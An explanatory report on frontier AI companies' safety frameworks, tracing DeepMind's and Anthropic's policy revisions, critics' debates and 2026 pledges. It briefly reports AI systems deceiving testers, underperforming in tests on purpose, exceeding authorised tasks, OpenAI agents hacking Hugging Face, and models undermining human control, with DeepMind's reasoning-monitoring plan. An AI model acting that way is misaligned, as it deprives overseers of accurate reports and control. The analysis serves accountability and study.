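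Twelve companies had a framework by May 2025, and the number was the same in December, when METR, which had first proposed such policies, updated its comparison of them. Four more companies had joined the pledge by then, making 20 signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed ten of the original 16 signatories. The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

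A published framework could also fall short of the pledge not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. By the end of 2025, only six of the 20 signatories had a policy with both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Cohere's policy had neither and was mostly about harms such as malware and discrimination. All twelve policies did include provisions for updating them.

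Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same number of frameworks on 65 criteria taken partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low. They acknowledged that this was partly natural in such a young field, but they also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. Outside reviews of compliance would help, and by May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission them, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

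The clearest disputes have been about late safety reports, because anyone can compare the dates. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 without the risk scorecard described in its own framework. Mowshowitz found this somewhat forgivable, since the model was arguably no more capable than GPT-4 in most respects, but still a bad precedent. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public, in what it called an experimental release, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. The companies had promised at Seoul to be open about their testing but set no date by which a report had to appear, so the text of the pledge does not settle the dispute.

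### How DeepMind revised its Framework

DeepMind published the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, six days before the Seoul deadline. It addressed the complaint about missing safeguards by recommending a security level for every CCL, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends RAND's level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Level 2 was not very demanding, since the first step above the status quo in the 2024 version was roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3.

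The new version also required a safety case, approved by a corporate body, before general release of any model that had reached a misuse CCL. It included a first plan for models that deliberately undermine human control, which relied on automatically monitoring their written reasoning. But it dropped the autonomy CCL and the sixfold testing schedule, and DeepMind now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". It also weakened the wording on pauses, saying that a response plan "may involve" putting work on hold.

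In September 2025 DeepMind added a CCL for harmful manipulation, which covered much of what Mowshowitz had found missing on persuasion. As Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, it also began to require safety cases for large internal deployments of models that had reached the research CCLs. This requirement was the most direct response to the argument over the word "deployment".

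Version 3.1, of April 2026, added lower thresholds for significant but less severe harm. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) noted that it was still the newest version in late September. By then DeepMind had dealt with most of the 2024 criticisms about coverage, but had done less about those about accountability.

| Criticism in 2024 | Position in version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| No safeguards tied to thresholds | Each CCL has a recommended security level, and a model that reaches one needs a safety case before release |
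| Internal use left out | High-risk internal use needs approval if a model has reached a research or misalignment threshold |
| Only misuse covered | Misalignment included |
| Testing schedule only an aim | Tests before a new frontier model's first external release, except some small, low-risk releases; no fixed compute interval |
| No promise to publish results | Still none; Google aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |
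| No outside accountability | Outside experts take part "as needed"; the company reviews its own compliance |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company consider its rivals' models. When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it can take into account that another public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards. It can also accept less than the recommended security if its protection matches that of comparable models. The argument for this is that withholding a model does little good if people can already get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest. The Seoul pledge had no such explicit exception, although a company could probably build one into its own definition of intolerable risk.

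Google has done more than its Framework requires. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. In October, Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses the model against the CCLs and covers independent testing and whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. This is far more than critics could have expected from the 2024 document, but Google could publish less next time without breaking any promise in the Framework.

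Google may also be changing which unit does the testing. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) that about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks were to move from DeepMind to the unit that handles public policy and government relations. The move could give them some distance from the people building the models, or expose them to more political and commercial pressure.

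### The Paris Call and other pledges of 2026

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The copy in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the company Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the declaration was open to new signatories, which may explain the extra countries. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

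The Paris Call goes further than the Seoul pledge in some ways. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, and to support independent testing where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also plan a common method for evaluating models and a system for sharing warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The Seoul pledge had no common limit either, but it required each company to define its own by a fixed date and promise to stop if it could not stay within it. The Paris Call requires neither. Mistral, for example, signed it after missing the Seoul deadline. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

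Google did join two other voluntary agreements that autumn. One was the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for developing AI responsibly that followed a meeting with King Charles III, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026). The other was a White House pledge that Google signed along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The pledge extends safety checks to outside audits and board supervision, the South Korean news site Newsway reported in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대* (2026). Outside audits would fill the largest remaining gap in DeepMind's Framework, if Google went through with them.

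## Anthropic's October 2024 revision and whether it binds the company

In its RSP of September 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, the kind of promise that DeepMind avoided. On 15 October 2024, Anthropic published a revised version that kept this promise but changed most of the rules for carrying it out.

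### What changed from the 2023 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) has two capability thresholds, one for weapons and one for AI research. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Testers estimate what such a person could do with the model, given money and up to a year, and compare that with what the same person could have done using the online resources of 2023. A model over this threshold needs ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft.

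The 2023 policy had also required ASL-3 for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 Anthropic reduced this trigger to a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic then has to test the model further and prepare stronger protections, but need not apply them. The company stated in its changelog that it had decided abilities at this level did not call for ASL-3, but gave no evidence.

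| | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs of self-replication | ASL-3 safeguards | More testing and preparation |
| Time between full tests, if effective compute has not grown fourfold | Three months | Six months |
| Basis for the decision | Scores on specified kinds of test | An argument that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| Effort to bring out a model's abilities | 1% of compute, plus a sixfold safety buffer | Whatever a realistic attacker would try |
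| ASL-3 safeguards | A list of measures | Results that the company must demonstrate |

Anthropic said the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often rather than well. Under the new rules, staff have to argue, as in a safety case, that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold even if outsiders later improve it with widely available methods. They must show that they have identified the likely routes to harm and tried as hard as an attacker would, using versions of the model without safety training. If they cannot make the case, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the threshold. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, since an unclear result counts against the model. But outsiders can no longer tell in advance which result would count as a failure.

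The security rules changed in a similar way. ASL-3 now required strong protection against most thieves, including criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, but not against governments that target Anthropic specifically. The company expected this to take 5–10% of its employees. In May, it had estimated that about 8% were working on security and related areas, so staying within that range required no change.

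In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic also admitted some lapses. Staff had finished one set of tests three days late, and the old policy had been unclear about how to record changes to the tests. In some tests, staff had not used standard ways of improving the model's answers, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk at most, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

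The three days hardly matter, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. The weak testing is more worrying. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger acknowledged on LessWrong that the testing had missed a significant part of what the models could do, but said the models were so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have changed the result.

### The research threshold

A model crosses the research threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or if it causes a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic defined this as two years of normal progress in a single year, and estimated normal progress by multiplying three annual growth rates for 2018 to 2024:

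- 4.2x from more computation
- 2.8x from better algorithms
- 3x from improvements made after the main training run.

The product is about 35, so effective compute had been growing roughly 35-fold a year. Two years at that rate gives 35 × 35, or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

The rounding makes little difference, since 1,000-fold growth is still 1.94 years of progress at the old rate. The 3x is a bigger problem because it was only an informal estimate. If the true figure was 2x, the threshold should have been about 550-fold, and if it was 4x, about 2,200-fold.

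Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised DeepMind's framework in May, had some small concerns about this threshold, including that it would be hard to measure. The threshold applies to the world's most capable model, which may belong to a rival that keeps its training figures secret. Effective compute also has to be inferred from a model's performance on chosen tasks, and Anthropic called the method an open research question. In practice, a company has to rely on a projection, because waiting to observe a full year of 1,000-fold growth would take too long.

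### Who decides, and who can change the rules

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a model is below a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over as officer that October. Amodei and the officer have to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up, before going ahead, but do not need approval from either. They also interpret the policy where it is ambiguous.

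The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve those changes after consulting the Trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

A footnote in the October 2024 policy allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In return, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy had a narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024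 a careless competitor was enough to trigger the exception, so Anthropic's central promise already depended on what other companies did.

### The argument under the announcement

One critic on LessWrong had read the 2023 policy as an attempt to draw red lines, and thought the new one replaced them with the personal judgment of Amodei and Kaplan. A chief executive has a strong incentive to release models. The critic found the reliance on personal judgment especially hard to accept because Amodei had put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%.

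Someone replied that the old policy had not fixed its tests in advance either, and that the critic had misread the new process. Under that process, the executives receive a report arguing that a model is below the threshold, and they approve or reject it. They can therefore overrule a team that thinks a model is safe, but they cannot clear a model that the team thinks is dangerous.

The critic conceded both points and apologised for reading the policy too quickly. But the critic still thought the old trigger, a score of at least 50% on a set of tasks, was more objective than an internal process the document barely described. The critic thought Anthropic had probably been judging the risk by eye all along, and was disappointed to see this become the official method.

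The reply was right about the text, though a veto is a limited safeguard when the people who write the report work for the people who approve it. The critic's remaining point also needs qualifying, because the five tasks in the 2023 policy were placeholders that Anthropic expected to change substantially. It could have kept the 50% mark and chosen harder tasks. A published score still has the advantage that outsiders can see when the company changes it.

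According to the same reply, the policy had another gap. If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standard in time, it could use interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance". The policy set no time limit on these measures and included no plan for what to do if the full standard proved unworkable. Amodei and Kaplan would also decide whether the interim measures were good enough.

Stein-Perlman made a more serious accusation, that Anthropic had misdescribed its own threshold. In its report on Claude 3 Opus, the company had treated a 50% score on the self-replication tasks as a "yellow line", or early warning, although the 2023 policy appeared to make the same score the trigger for ASL-3. Hubinger answered that this was a difference in terminology, since a yellow line was the point at which Anthropic could no longer rule out the dangerous ability. Another reader checked both documents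 and largely agreed with Hubinger, because the policy's 50% referred to a broad class of tasks and the yellow line to five particular ones. This reader still thought Anthropic had either picked a poor warning test or found the tasks too easy and failed to mention it. Stein-Perlman apologised and corrected the claim publicly.

Stein-Perlman also changed position on security. Stein-Perlman had at first found the new ASL-3 standard too vague, but another commenter pointed out that it was more specific about which attackers the protections had to stop. Stein-Perlman then agreed that it was better to promise a process, ideally with outside auditors, because nobody knew which protections would work best and promising particular ones in advance could waste effort.

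Hubinger and Stein-Perlman did not settle a smaller dispute about the word "routinely". Anthropic had promised to check routinely whether six months had passed since the last full test. Hubinger saw no difference between this and a promise to test at least every six months. The intention was probably the same, but Stein-Perlman wanted wording that made Anthropic's commitment clear to outsiders.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic argued that no outside organisation could yet do the auditing, and cited METR's statements about its limits. A METR employee replied that companies' limited willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity, and that Anthropic could do substantially more. The reply is fairly strong evidence against Anthropic's position because it comes from someone at the organisation Hatfield-Dodds cited.

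### The LeCun test

Sam Bowman of Anthropic had proposed a demanding standard for such policies six weeks earlier, in *The Checklist*. He called it the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who is sceptical of warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI). If another company adopted Anthropic's policy as binding, under a leader who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense, the policy should still make that company behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious.

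The October policy would probably not have passed. A sceptic would have had to run tests and publish summaries, and the yearly reviewer might have noticed a missing step. But the sceptic could still have accepted a thin argument as "compelling", read unclear passages generously and approved weak interim measures. Bowman found it hard to see how the RSP could pass unless Anthropic agreed to defer to outside organisations on the biggest decisions. One commenter doubted that the board could fill this role, because its members would probably defer to experts who agreed with the company's leaders.

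In November, Stein-Perlman wrote that nobody knew how to write a policy that passed the test without being extremely conservative. Even when people agree on which abilities are dangerous, they struggle to design good evaluations for them in advance or decide which safeguards would be enough. A company could pass by promising never to train a model above a certain size, but it would give up many harmless models too. This difficulty explains the vagueness more convincingly than bad faith does, though outsiders still have to trust the company.

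SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's rating. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with general descriptions, when the policy should have become more specific as the company gained experience. Stein-Perlman agreed that the new policy was vaguer, but thought SaferAI had overstated how precise the old one was. SaferAI's main example was also misleading because it compared the old score for self-replication with the new threshold for a different ability, AI research. Its warning that Anthropic could relax its requirements as models improved has proved better founded.

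### How the promise changed

Anthropic made two more changes in the spring of 2025. In March it dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, saying that abilities do not fall neatly into levels. Paul Christiano had praised a similar commitment in 2023. In May, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders.

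In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), a freelance journalist accused the company of abandoning an early promise. A reply called this false, because the policy did list thresholds for ASL-4 and Anthropic had tested the model against them. But as Williams and Freund noted, Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a public marked-up copy of the policy, where it was easy to miss.

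Claude Opus 4 is also some of the best evidence that the policy affected what Anthropic did. The ASL-3 protections took a lot of work, and the company credits the RSP with forcing it to do work it would otherwise have found hard to prioritise. Anthropic might have built the protections anyway, but a public threshold probably helped the safety teams get resources.

Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. It moved stronger protection against theft by governments to the recommendations. It also put new safety goals in a public roadmap and described them as "not hard commitments". Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world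 might be less safe.

Anthropic retained a promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It would delay if it had a clear lead and could not make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or if all its competitors at that level could make such an argument but it could not. If even one competitor at that level could not make the argument, neither condition would be met and the promise would not require Anthropic to delay.

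Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP and had always warned that it might if other companies did not make similar commitments. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy answered that the old text was clearly presented as unconditional, so the rewrite was a massive change.

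The 2024 footnote supports Karnofsky, but the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models was in the opening paragraph and the exception was near the end, so people understandably relied on the promise and missed the exception. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) also expressed regret at the loss of hard commitments, but argued that giving them up openly was more honest than quietly breaking them later.

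Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively, then more positively. They saw that thresholds with burdensome requirements had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. If Anthropic kept the old promise, it would have to either fall behind or use the exception and argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They preferred that Anthropic change the promise openly and report regularly on the risks of its public models and some internal ones. But they warned that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting.

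SB 53, the California law that fines large developers for breaking their published frameworks, may not close this gap. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for its legal duties and describes the RSP as voluntary.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The changelog in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows that some rules were tightened and others loosened. In April the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, which improved oversight. In July Anthropic stopped promising to show fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

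The research threshold changed in both April and July. Under the July version, a model does not cross it if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. For example, if progress would otherwise have fallen to half its old rate, and AI doubles it back to that rate, the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Stein-Perlman had worried about much the same thing in 2024.

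The new reporting gives outsiders more to examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misalignment as numbered claims and lists ways they could be wrong, including that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic judged this itself by comparing its automated system with the results of its public bug bounties.

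### When companies hold back a model

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. This costly decision counts against the view that companies will never act on their own safety tests. It rested on how a model behaved, which Hubinger had said in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to test.

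The delay is weaker evidence that a voluntary policy was enough. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer and California's attorney general was already investigating, so the company had legal and commercial reasons to be careful. Customers also have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

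*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic went further on 30 November, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Earlier that month, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its RSP, so the policy may have played some role in the pause. Since April, the RSP had stated that Anthropic would strongly consider a pause even where it had not promised one. Amodei wrote that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The pause shows that Anthropic was willing in November 2026, but its policy also lets it decide when to resume releases.
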